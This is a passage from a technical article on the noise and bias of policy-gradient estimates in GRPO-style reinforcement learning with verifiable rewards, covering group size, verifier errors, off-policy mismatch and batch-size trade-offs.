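ĝ − g = (1/K) Σ [sᵢ(rᵢ − μ) − g] − (1/(K(K − 1))) Σ sᵢ(rⱼ − μ),

with the second sum over ordered pairs of different completions. The first part is the error one would make if one knew the expected reward exactly. The second part is the cost of not knowing it. For each i, the average of rⱼ − μ over the other completions is bᵢ − μ, the error of the leave-one-out baseline, so the second part equals the average of sᵢ(bᵢ − μ).

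The two parts are uncorrelated. The product of a term from the first and a term from the second always contains a score or a centred reward, r − μ, from a completion that appears nowhere else in the product. Scores and centred rewards both have mean zero, so the product does too, and the mean squared errors of the two parts add up.

The first part is an average of K independent vectors, so its expected squared length is that of a single vector divided by K. Squaring the second part produces a great many products, but nearly all of them vanish for the reason just given. Two kinds survive. The product of sᵢ(rⱼ − μ) with itself has expected value E‖s‖² Var(r), and its product with the mirror image sⱼ(rᵢ − μ) has expected value ‖g‖². Each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs yields one product of each kind, and the square of the prefactor divides the total by K²(K − 1)². The expected squared length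 of the second part is therefore

(E‖s‖² Var(r) + ‖g‖²) / (K(K − 1)).

### The three-term formula

With many prompts, each prompt x has its own gradient gₓ and expected reward μₓ. From here on, g stands for the average of gₓ over all prompts, which is the direction an update ought to follow. The estimate for each prompt is unbiased, so the errors it makes are uncorrelated with the difference gₓ − g. Averaging over B independent prompts divides everything by B:

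MSE = c₁/B + c₂/(BK) + c₃/(BK(K − 1)).

| Constant | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | E‖gₓ − g‖² | How widely the gradients of different prompts scatter around their average |
| c₂ | E‖s(r − μₓ) − gₓ‖² | How widely single completions scatter around their prompt's gradient when the baseline is exact |
| c₃ | E[E(‖s‖² given x) Var(r given x) + ‖gₓ‖²] | How strongly errors in the estimated baseline disturb the gradient |

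The three terms are the prompt error, the completion error and the baseline error. More prompts reduce all three, but larger groups reduce only the completion and baseline errors. With 64 prompts, a prompt error of c₁/64 would remain even with unlimited completions for each prompt.

The constants c₂ and c₃ tend to be close. If the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the squared deviation of the reward, c₃ exceeds c₂ by twice the average squared length of gₓ, which is small next to either constant when noise dominates. Gong and colleagues measured ratios of c₃ to c₂ between 0.91 and 1.01. If we set the two constants equal, the last two terms combine into c₂/(B(K − 1)). Estimating the baseline then reduces accuracy by as much as losing one completion per prompt.

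*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives the same K − 1 in a different way. For one prompt and rewards of −1 and +1, it finds a variance of 4σ²p(1 − p)/(K − 1), where σ² is the variance of the projected score. The derivation assumes that the projected score and the reward are uncorrelated. The gradient is the covariance of the two, so this assumption makes the projected gradient zero, and the formula describes only noise. The assumption may still be a good approximation for most directions in a large model.

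### Adding parameters that have nothing to do with correctness

The one-parameter model's only parameter controls whether the answer is right. A language model also has many parameters that affect the wording, the layout, or the choice between two equally good methods. To imitate these, we can add parameters whose score components have mean zero, are independent of the reward, and have a total variance of 100 (for example, 100 components with variance 1 each). The true gradient is zero in all the new directions, so its length is still 0.1875 at p = 0.25.

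The reward variance is also 0.1875, so the new components add 0.1875 × 100 = 18.75 to both c₂ and c₃. For a single prompt the error then looks like this:

| | Original parameter | Added parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| c₂ | 0.047 | 18.75 | 18.80 |
| c₃ | 0.070 | 18.75 | 18.82 |
| MSE with K = 4 | 0.018 | 6.25 | 6.27 |

The 0.018 in the first column is the square of the standard deviation of 0.133 in the original example, so the formula agrees with the direct count. With the added parameters, the root mean squared error rises to 2.50, or 13 times the length of the gradient. About 99.7% of the mean squared error lies in directions where there is nothing to learn. Using all six pairs of the four completions gives a mean squared error of 6.27, while splitting the completions into two separate pairs would give 9.40.

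The noise is so large because the verifier gives each completion a single reward, and the update multiplies the completion's entire score by it. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when rewards are sparse, the final outcome scales every token's contribution. Suppose the only correct completion in a group defines its variables in a list. The update then makes both the correct algebra and the list more likely. Over many completions the effect on lists cancels, because wrong answers use them just as often, but four completions are far too few for that.

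If the unrelated components have total variance V, their noise is p(1 − p)V/(K − 1), and the squared gradient of the original parameter is p²(1 − p)². The two are equal at

K = 1 + V / (p(1 − p)),

which is about 534 here. Including the small error in the original parameter, it takes 536 completions of this one prompt to bring the signal-to-noise ratio up to 1.

Nobody samples that many completions per prompt, and training does not need them, because the noise from the random wording of completions also averages out across prompts. If every prompt had the same gradient and the same success rate, 179 prompts with four completions each would also reach a ratio of 1. This would take 716 completions instead of 536, because each small group has to estimate its own baseline, which adds noise. But real prompts have different gradients, so sampling a single prompt 536 times would accurately estimate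 that prompt's gradient rather than the average across prompts. This raises the question of how to divide a budget of completions between more prompts and more completions per prompt.

### The best group size for a fixed budget

Suppose an update can afford N completions in total, so that B = N/K. Substituting this into the formula and multiplying by N gives

N × MSE = c₁K + c₂ + c₃/(K − 1) = c₁ + c₂ + c₁(K − 1) + c₃/(K − 1).

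The last two terms have the product c₁c₃ whatever K is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens at K − 1 = √(c₃/c₁). The best group size is therefore

K* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁),

and the smallest possible error is (c₁ + c₂ + 2√(c₁c₃))/N. In practice one rounds K* to a whole number, and it has to be at least 2 for the leave-one-out baseline to exist.

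The completion constant c₂ drops out of the formula because N completions produce the same completion error however they are divided among prompts. The budget N also drops out, so the formula implies that a laboratory that doubles its budget should double the number of prompts and keep the group size the same.

For example, let c₁ = 1 and c₂ = c₃ = 49, so that K* = 8. The table gives each part of N × MSE.

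| Group size (K) | Prompt error | Completion error | Baseline error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 49 | 49 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 49 | 16.3 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 49 | 7 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 49 | 3.3 | 68.3 |
| 32 | 32 | 49 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| 64 | 64 | 49 | 0.8 | 113.8 |

The curve is fairly flat near its minimum, and halving or doubling the group size from 8 raises it by less than 10%. Gong and colleagues derive the exact increase over the minimum, which is c₁(K − K*)²/(K − 1) on the scale of the table. Using four completions too few adds 5.3, while using four too many adds only 1.5, so it is safer to choose a group size a few completions larger when c₁ and c₃ are uncertain.

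Zhou and colleagues' earlier formula for the best group size was √(c₃/c₁), without the added 1, because they approximated the baseline term by c₃/(BK²). In the example, their formula gives 7 instead of 8. The difference matters only when the best group size is small.

In the three-term formula, the only reason to sample a prompt more than once is to compute the baseline from the group of completions. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) splits the variance into a part between prompts and a part within prompts, for a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Because this baseline doesn't come from the group, there is no third term, and the remaining variance, c₁K + c₂, is smallest at K = 1. The paper therefore proposes to predict each prompt's expected reward from the model's internal states and to spend the budget on more prompts. A poor prediction adds noise of its own, so the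 case for groups depends on how accurate the alternative baselines are.

### How close GRPO comes to an oracle

Zhou and colleagues compare GRPO with an oracle, a hypothetical algorithm that subtracts the exact expected reward for every prompt. The oracle's error consists of the first two terms of the formula. The third term shrinks faster than the second as K grows, so GRPO's error approaches the oracle's for large groups. Zhou and colleagues call this the oracle property and suggest that it explains why GRPO works so well without a value model.

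For a single prompt with c₂ = c₃, GRPO's error exceeds the oracle's by a fraction 1/(K − 1), which is 100% at K = 2, 33% at K = 4, 14% at K = 8 and 1.6% at K = 64. Zhou and colleagues point to DeepSeek's original group size of 64, where this excess is negligible, but many later training runs have used smaller groups.

Their experiment is consistent with these figures. They wrote 500 integer arithmetic questions and measured the error of the gradient estimates for three versions of a model with half a billion parameters: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version with worked examples in its prompt. In every case the estimate without a baseline was the noisiest and the oracle estimate was the most accurate. The leave-one-out estimate was already close to the oracle at K = 8 and almost indistinguishable from it at K = 32 and 64. The model is small by current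 standards, but the result depends mainly on the ratio of c₃ to c₂, and there is no obvious reason for that ratio to change with model size.

The formal statement compares the errors after dropping higher-order terms in 1/K, so it does not cover a group of four completions. At that size, the estimated baseline may give practically no benefit. In the extended example, the MSE is 6.28 with no baseline, 6.27 with the leave-one-out baseline and 4.70 with the exact one. More generally, when noise unrelated to correctness dominates, the error is pV/K with no baseline and p(1 − p)V/(K − 1) with the leave-one-out baseline. The leave-one-out error is smaller only if pK > 1, meaning the group contains more than one correct answer on average. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and eight completions, the leave-one-out baseline makes the error about 3% larger than using no baseline.

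In one case, GRPO's error never approaches the oracle's in relative terms. In the original one-parameter model at p = 0.5, the oracle makes no error, so c₂ is zero, but the leave-one-out estimate still has an MSE of 0.125/(K(K − 1)). In *Lecture 25* of a course on statistical theory, Rinaldo and Mesner (2016) call a U-statistic of this kind degenerate. This case is a curiosity here, because any noise unrelated to correctness makes c₂ positive.

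A more practical question is whether the oracle deserves its name. Li and colleagues give the baseline that minimizes the variance, a result they trace to earlier work:

b* = E[r‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²].

The best baseline, b*, is an average reward that gives more weight to completions with longer scores. It equals the expected reward only if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated, which is not true in the one-parameter model. In that model b* is 1 − p, so at p = 0.25 it is 0.75, while the expected reward is 0.25. Using b* there removes the error completely. With the added parameters, b* falls to 0.251 because the unrelated components make all scores roughly equal in length, and the expected reward is then almost the best baseline. In a real model, b* and the expected reward can still differ, for example if wrong answers tend to be longer and so have longer scores.

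Even a perfect baseline would leave most of the noise in place. In the example, the oracle's MSE of 4.70 is still 134 times the squared gradient, so its typical error is more than 11 times the size of the gradient.

### What the formula assumes and omits

The derivation assumes independent prompts, independent completions from the current model, the same K for every prompt, and rewards and scores with finite variance. Zhou and colleagues assume bounded rewards, a condition that verifier rewards satisfy. For example, a verifier that gives one point for a correct answer and one for the right format produces rewards between 0 and 2.

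Training software usually draws prompts without replacement, so no prompt repeats until the model has seen them all. This multiplies the prompt error by roughly 1 minus the fraction of the data set in the batch. With 128 prompts out of 10,000, the factor is 0.987, so Gong and colleagues reasonably ignore it.

More importantly, the formula describes a gradient that isn't divided by the reward's standard deviation or the completion's length, and that involves no KL penalty, clipping or reuse of old samples.

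Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the pair structure, because each pair's weight then depends on the rewards of the whole group. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate still approaches a U-statistic as K grows, provided the true standard deviation stays away from zero. Very easy and very hard prompts nearly violate this condition.

Reusing a batch for several updates introduces a bias because the completions come from a slightly older model and GRPO corrects for this only token by token. Larger groups do not reduce this bias. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, the squared bias grows with the square of the learning rate times the number of updates per batch. The bound also contains a factor 1/ε, where ε is a floor on the model's probabilities. If the floor applies to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, ε can't exceed 0.00001, so the bound is useful for seeing how the bias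 scales but gives little information about its size.

Both papers analyse plain gradient ascent, while most training runs use Adam, an optimizer that averages recent gradients and rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. The three-term formula still holds for the gradient estimate passed to Adam. But the MSE weights errors in all directions equally and Adam does not, so the group size with the lowest MSE may not give the most accurate step.

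## Errors from the verifier and from mismatched policies

All three terms in the formula shrink as an update uses more prompts. But the formula assumes that the verifier is correct and that the completions come from the current model. When either assumption fails, the gradient estimate is biased, and extra completions only bring it closer to the wrong value.

### Random mistakes by the verifier

Verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an exact-match checker that rejects a correct answer because the model wrote a fraction in an equivalent form. A test suite that covers too few cases can pass a program that has a bug.

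Let f⁺ be the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong answer, and f⁻ the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose the mistakes are random and these rates are the same for all completions. If r is the reward a completion deserves, the reward it gets on average is

f⁺ + (1 − f⁺ − f⁻) r.

If the verifier has false positive rate f⁺ and false negative rate f⁻, a wrong answer gets an expected reward of f⁺ and a right one gets 1 − f⁻. The constant f⁺ does not affect the expected gradient, so the expected gradient is (1 − f⁺ − f⁻)g, which is shorter than the true gradient g but has the same direction.

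Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong completions (f⁺ = 0.05) and rejects 15% of correct ones (f⁻ = 0.15), and the policy answers correctly with probability p = 0.25. Out of 100 completions, the verifier accepts on average 21.25 of the 25 correct ones and 3.75 of the 75 wrong ones. The total is 25, the same as with a perfect verifier, so the rewards have the same variance. If most of the noise is unrelated to correctness, its size stays the same while the signal shrinks to 1 − f⁺ − f⁻ = 0.8 of its length. Because the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of completions, restoring the signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many completions.

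Verifier errors do much more harm on very hard or very easy prompts, where they also raise the variance of the reward. The table uses the same two error rates throughout.

| Success rate (p) | Share of completions accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Completions needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 85% | 8.6 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 53% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 15% | 1.56 |
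| 0.5 | 45% | 5.6% | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 77% | 0.6% | 3.1 |

False positives also make prompts the model rarely solves look useful. At p = 0.01, only 8% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. With the imperfect verifier, 38% of groups have mixed rewards, and most of those contain no right answer.

If f⁺ and f⁻ add up to 1, the verdict carries no information about correctness. If they add up to more than 1, which can happen when the answer key contains a mistake, the update pushes the model away from right answers. If the rates differ between prompts, each prompt's gradient shrinks by its own factor, and the batch average can change direction even though the individual gradients do not.

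### Mistakes that depend on style

Most verifiers are deterministic, so the same text always gets the same verdict. Their mistakes behave like random ones only if the mistakes are unrelated to the score within both the right answers and the wrong answers. Language models used as judges can violate this condition badly. El Mansouri and colleagues mention judges that accept wrong solutions just because they contain a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step."

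We can see the effect by giving the one-parameter model a second logistic parameter that controls only whether an answer contains the phrase. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers currently contain it. The judge rejects 15% of right answers, as before. It now accepts 10% of the wrong answers that contain the phrase and none of the other wrong answers, so the overall false-positive rate is still 5%.

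The second parameter has no effect on correctness, so its true gradient is zero. With this judge, the expected gradient at p = 0.25 is 0.15 for correctness and 0.019 for the phrase, which tilts the update about 7 degrees from the true gradient. On a prompt with p = 0.01, the components are 0.008 for correctness and 0.025 for the phrase, so the update reinforces the phrase about three times as strongly as the right answer. A larger group would only estimate this wrong direction more precisely. The false-positive rate also rises during training, reaching 10% once every answer contains the phrase.

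### Correcting the rewards

When mistakes are random and their rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias. El Mansouri and colleagues borrow it from work on supervised learning with wrong labels. It replaces the observed reward r̃ by

r̂ = (r̃ − f⁺) / (1 − f⁺ − f⁻).

In the example, an accepted completion gets a reward of 1.1875 and a rejected one gets −0.0625. Averaged over the verifier's errors, each completion's reward equals the one an error-free verifier would give.

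At p = 0.25, the correction raises the variance of the reward from 0.1875 to 0.293. El Mansouri and colleagues give the excess as [p f⁻(1 − f⁻) + (1 − p) f⁺(1 − f⁺)] / (1 − f⁺ − f⁻)². The correction makes both the signal and the noise 1.25 times larger, so their ratio does not improve and the prompt still needs 1.56 times as many completions. The correction also doesn't help with the persuasive phrase, because it scales both components of the tilted gradient by the same factor.

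In the original GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore subtract the excess from the observed variance and divide by the square root of the remainder, which estimates the standard deviation under a perfect verifier.

They first tested the method by flipping correct verdicts at known rates. The table gives some results for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

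| Model and task | f⁺, f⁻ | Accuracy with perfect verifier | With mistakes, uncorrected | With mistakes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.05, 0.15 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.05, 0.15 | 65.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

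The correction helped in every row, but perhaps not for the reason its derivation suggests. The experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts, so once Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, f⁺ drops out and the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for drifting from the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that regularization explains why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the version trained with a perfect verifier. Larger steps and a weaker penalty are a simpler explanation. An uncorrected run with a retuned learning rate and penalty would distinguish the two explanations, but the main results compare only corrected, uncorrected and noiseless runs.

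El Mansouri and colleagues also trained with real reward models as verifiers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and made half of the answers wrong by changing numbers or inserting bugs. One reward model accepted only 2% of these wrong answers but rejected 39% of the right ones. With that model as the verifier, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. The trained model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, which would make the false-positive rate during training higher than the estimate.

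### Randomness in model-based judges

A model-based judge may also give the same text different scores on different calls. If these fluctuations average to zero for every completion, they do not bias the gradient. They add their variance σ² to the variance of the reward, so sampling more completions reduces their effect.

Random errors in the judge's scores matter more when the true scores vary less. Errors with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 add 0.01 to the variance, which is only about 5% of the reward variance of 0.1875 in the running example. But if the judge is grading essays whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the total variance is five times the true variance, and reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio takes five times as many completions. Averaging the scores from several judge calls per completion also reduces this noise, and it takes less compute than generating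 more completions when grading takes much less compute than generating.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations. Their reward is a weighted average of six scores. Three come from nearly deterministic checks and three from language models, each with noise of about 0.10. Averaging reduces the noise in the reward to about 0.03. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam call this an order of magnitude smaller than the noise in a single score, but 0.03 is about a third of 0.10. Averaging also shrinks the real differences in each score, so the drop in noise overstates the benefit.

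Noise of 0.03 can still matter in this setup. Training samples two presentations per prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their scores, so the higher-scoring one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close the scores are. If the true scores differ by 0.02 and the noise is normally distributed, the judge scores the worse presentation higher about 32% of the time.

They also store each score and reuse it if the same text comes up again. This makes the reward reproducible but not more accurate, because the stored score keeps whatever error the first call made. Long sampled presentations are almost never identical, so nearly every completion still gets a new error.

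### Learning from another model's completions

Most training systems use one program to generate completions and another to compute gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out that small differences between the programs change on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own samples, into off-policy training, in which the samples come from a different model. The sampler is the model that writes the completions, with probabilities Q(y), and the trainer is the model that the update changes, with probabilities P(y).

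The derivation of the gradient estimate assumes that the average score is zero. That is true when the samples and the scores both come from P, but not when the samples come from Q. In the one-parameter model, suppose the trainer answers correctly with probability 0.30 while the sampler's probability is still 0.25. A right answer has score 0.70 and a wrong one −0.30, so the average score over the sampler's answers is 0.25 × 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.30 = −0.05. If every answer earned a reward of 1, there would be nothing to learn, but without a baseline the update would still push the trainer's probability from 0.30 back towards 0.25.

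*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this effect drift. Subtracting the group mean removes it when all rewards are equal, but not in general. A completion that has started well has a positive expected advantage, so the trainer moves towards the sampler's token distribution for the rest of the completion, even on tokens that don't affect the answer. The system then copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler, which distorts them again, and the errors can accumulate over many updates.

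### Importance weights

Importance weights correct for the mismatch. Multiplying each completion's contribution by

w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

turns an average over the sampler's completions into an average over the trainer's. In the example, right answers get weight 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and wrong ones get 0.70/0.75 = 0.933. The weighted average score is 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.933 × 0.30 = 0, as it should be.

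The weight w can vary widely for long completions. The probability of a completion is a product over its tokens, so w is a product of token ratios. If every ratio in a completion of 10,000 tokens were 1.001, the weight would be about 22,000, and if every ratio were 0.999, it would be about 0.00005. These are extreme cases, because a token's ratio averages exactly 1 under the sampler. But the weight can also vary widely when the ratios fluctuate independently. If the logarithm of each ratio is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2 over 10,000 tokens, and the mean squared weight is e⁴, about 55. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 completions then have an effective sample size of only about 18. At 0.03 per token, the mean squared weight is about 8,100, and a single completion can dominate the batch.

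GRPO avoids the product by giving each token only its own ratio. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show what this leaves out. For a completion of two tokens with ratios ρ₁ and ρ₂, the exact change in weight is

ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₁ − 1)ρ₂ + (ρ₂ − 1).

The token-by-token version replaces the factor ρ₂ in the first term by 1. When both ratios are 1.1, it gives 0.20 instead of 0.21. In longer completions, each token's term should be multiplied by all later ratios, but the token-by-token version omits these factors.

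Yoon and colleagues bound the resulting bias by 2T(T − 1)D² for rewards between 0 and 1, where D is the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities in any context. The bound is loose for long completions. At T = 10,000, it exceeds 1, the largest possible change in expected reward, unless D is below about 0.00007. Their method keeps only the ratios of the next few tokens. Keeping more ratios reduces the bias, but the bound on the sampling error grows exponentially with the number kept. They confirmed this trade-off in a toy model with three letters and seven positions. Their method matched or beat GRPO on reasoning benchmarks.

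### Clipping

Even a single token's ratio can be large. If the sampler gives a rare token probability 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the ratio is 10. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio. With a cap of 2, this token keeps only a fifth of its proper weight. Capping reduces the variance but introduces a bias that does not shrink as the number of completions grows. Several open-source training libraries adopted a truncated correction after Yao and colleagues proposed it.

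PPO and GRPO use a different rule. With the common range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token whose ratio has reached 1.3 contributes no gradient if its completion was right, because its probability has already risen enough. If the completion was wrong, the token still contributes, so the update can bring its probability back down. The rule keeps the trainer close to the sampler, which limits the bias from the missing products, but it discards part of the signal.

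Marek and Ryabinin propose subtracting the average score at each token instead. They can compute this average from the next-token probabilities, so it adds no random weight. In practice, they store the sampler's 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest. Subtracting the average removes the drift, but the remaining signal still reflects the completions the sampler tends to write, rather than those the trainer tends to write. With models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat importance weighting when the sampler ran at reduced numerical precision, and its advantage grew as the precision fell.

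### Weight lag and kernel mismatch

The sampler can differ from the trainer because its weights are older. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains that in synchronous training, the trainer can't start computing gradients until every completion in the batch is finished. A single long completion can leave chips idle. Marek and Ryabinin note that some coding tasks take minutes while others take hours or days. Asynchronous training lets the sampler continue while the trainer updates, so a completion may come from weights that are many updates old. This number of updates is called the weight lag. Reusing a batch for several updates also creates a lag, and so affects how large a batch is worth collecting.

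Even with identical weights, the sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token. They use different kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chip. The sampler writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole text at once, so their kernels often add the same numbers in a different order. The order matters because computers round after each addition. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between: (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2, because 2.5 rounds to 2.

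Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, removed this mismatch on 64 of Google's TPU chips. They fixed the order of additions within and across chips and had the trainer reuse the sampler's forward computation. The trainer and sampler then computed the same log-probability for every sampled token, down to the last bit.

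### REINFORCE Zero and other evidence

Aligned kernels cannot remove weight lag, so their benefit to asynchronous training is not obvious. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports November 2026 results for REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact that combines aligned kernels with unclipped importance weights. The method trained stably for 20,000 updates, learned at a lag of 64 updates, and processed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. These figures may come from different runs. The lag of 64 was on tool-use tasks, while the lags on mathematics were 2 and 8.

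The speed comparison uses aligned kernels on both sides, so it isolates the benefit of asynchrony. It measures steps per unit of time, not the time needed to reach a given accuracy. If learning from older completions makes each step less useful, the speedup in reaching a given accuracy is smaller than 2.40.

Shen and colleagues attribute the stability to a difference between the two kinds of mismatch. They argue that the effect of weight lag changes smoothly and can be controlled with importance weights, whereas kernel mismatch fluctuates and persists despite them. In theory, full importance weights correct both, because the ratio P/Q does not depend on why the two models differ. Any difference in how well the weights correct them must therefore come from the variance of the weights or from the token-by-token approximation. REINFORCE Zero also weights each token separately, so its weights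 do not explode with length, but its gradient estimate can still be biased even without clipping.

Other groups have also found that kernel mismatch can do harm. *IsoExec* (2026), a vLLM blog post by Alexander Jiang and the SkyRL team, describes a ByteDance study in which mismatch alone could destabilize training. It also describes a Fireworks run in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed after around 20 steps. A run with exactly matching kernels discarded no tokens and stayed stable. The comparison shows that matching the kernels helped, but it doesn't show whether the collapse was caused by the mismatch itself or by the loss of so many tokens.

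Mismatched policies do not always harm training. Marek and Ryabinin found that plain policy gradients trained stably for 800 steps when the sampler's precision was only mildly reduced, and performed about as well as the corrected methods. They had trouble finding realistic setups in which the best corrections differed measurably within a small compute budget, perhaps because drift takes time to build up.

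They also call eliminating the mismatch impractical because it would slow sampling too much. The newer figures from Shen and colleagues weaken that objection. Exact agreement reduced sampling throughput by 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and on its successor the speed of a sampling step stayed within 10% of the fast version's. Developers who deliberately run the sampler at lower precision to save compute will still have a mismatch, so a correction like score centering remains useful for them.

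Kernel alignment may not be the only way to train with large lags. *Stable Asynchrony* controls the variance from importance weights by shrinking unreliable updates and choosing a baseline suited to off-policy samples. Training remained stable with completions 128 steps old, and on a long tool-use task the method matched synchronous training's results 2.5 times as fast. That comparison accounts for how much the model learned, unlike a count of steps per second.

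## Whether to sample more prompts or more completions per prompt

A budget of 1,024 completions per update can cover 64 prompts with 16 completions each, 128 prompts with 8, or 1,024 prompts with 1. Changing the split is an attractive way to reduce noise because it requires no extra sampling, but researchers disagree about which split is best. Some hold that nearly all the noise comes from the random draw of completions, so that for B prompts with K completions each, only the total N = BK matters. Others hold that an update should cover as many different prompts as possible, because extra completions for one prompt provide no information about the others.

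### The gradient noise scale and the critical batch size

The view that only the total matters grew out of research on supervised learning, where the question was how large a batch is worth using. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, answered it with a quantity called the gradient noise scale:

ν = tr(Σ) / ‖g‖²

Here tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient from a single example, summed over all parameters. A batch of N independent examples has an MSE of tr(Σ)/N, so ν is the batch size at which the root mean squared error equals the gradient's length. The 536 completions that brought the signal-to-noise ratio to 1 in the extended one-parameter model are essentially a noise scale for that prompt. Ai2, which developed the *Tulu 3* recipe, explains that a large noise scale favours large batches because the steps from small batches are so noisy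 that it takes many of them to move in the right direction.

The noise scale also determines how far the estimate points away from the true gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive an approximation for the expected cosine of the angle between the two, which for an unbiased estimate is

1 / √(1 + ν/N).

When the batch size equals the noise scale, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. With a batch a hundred times smaller, the angle is about 84 degrees, so the step is almost perpendicular to the correct direction. Wei and colleagues focus on direction because optimizers such as Adam largely ignore the gradient's overall length.

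Larger batches give better steps, so training needs fewer of them, but with diminishing returns. McCandlish and colleagues model the number of updates needed to reach a given performance as

updates = U (1 + N_crit / N),

where U is the number needed with an endless batch and N_crit is the critical batch size. Multiplying by N gives the number of examples used, U (N + N_crit). At the critical batch size, both numbers are twice their minimum. If N_crit is 8,000, a batch of 1,000 takes nine times the minimum number of updates but only 12.5% more examples than necessary. A batch of 32,000 takes only 25% more updates than the minimum, but five times as many examples.

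*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) relates the critical batch size to the noise scale for plain gradient steps on a curved loss. A step of size ε along the estimated gradient improves the loss by ε‖g‖² minus a curvature term. If the curvature is h in every direction, this term is ½ε²h(‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/N), where tr(Σ)/N appears because noise lengthens the step. With the best choice of ε, the net improvement is proportional to 1/(1 + ν/N), so the critical batch size equals the noise scale ν.

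McCandlish and colleagues found that in carefully tuned training runs, the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, across critical batch sizes from 20 to over 10 million. But the calculation assumes plain gradient steps, even curvature and a learning rate tuned for every batch size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) questions whether the noise scale is a meaningful guide for language models, which are often trained with Adam and may have very uneven curvature.

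In RLVR an update draws its completions in groups, so they are not independent examples. The three-term formula gives the noise scale in completions as

ν = (c₁K + c₂ + c₃/(K − 1)) / ‖g‖².

To say that only the total N matters is to say that the numerator hardly changes with K.

### Evidence that only the total matters

There is good reason to expect most of the gradient noise to come from sampling completions rather than from the choice of prompts. The differences between the average gradients of two mathematics problems could be minor compared with the noise from thousands of tokens that have little to do with correctness.

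*Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extends the noise-scale model to a GRPO-style objective, separating the noise between prompts from the noise within prompts. It also measures the critical batch size in training. Most of the noise was within prompts, and the effective batch size was approximately BK, the number of prompts times the number of completions per prompt. If this holds generally, developers can choose the split between prompts and completions to suit their hardware or data set.

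Bansal and colleagues also found that reusing completions for further updates substantially raises the critical batch size. In their model, the policy drifts away from the one that generated the completions, which increases the noise within prompts, so a larger batch is needed to average it out. They consider this useful because a laboratory can spread a larger batch over more chips before it begins to waste samples. However, a higher critical batch size does not necessarily mean that training needs fewer completions, since it can rise because each completion has become less informative.

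The most detailed sweep is in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight completions per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update. They used each batch for one update and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The table shows what each run needed to reach 77% on problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

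| Prompts (B) | Completions per update | Updates | Completions used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
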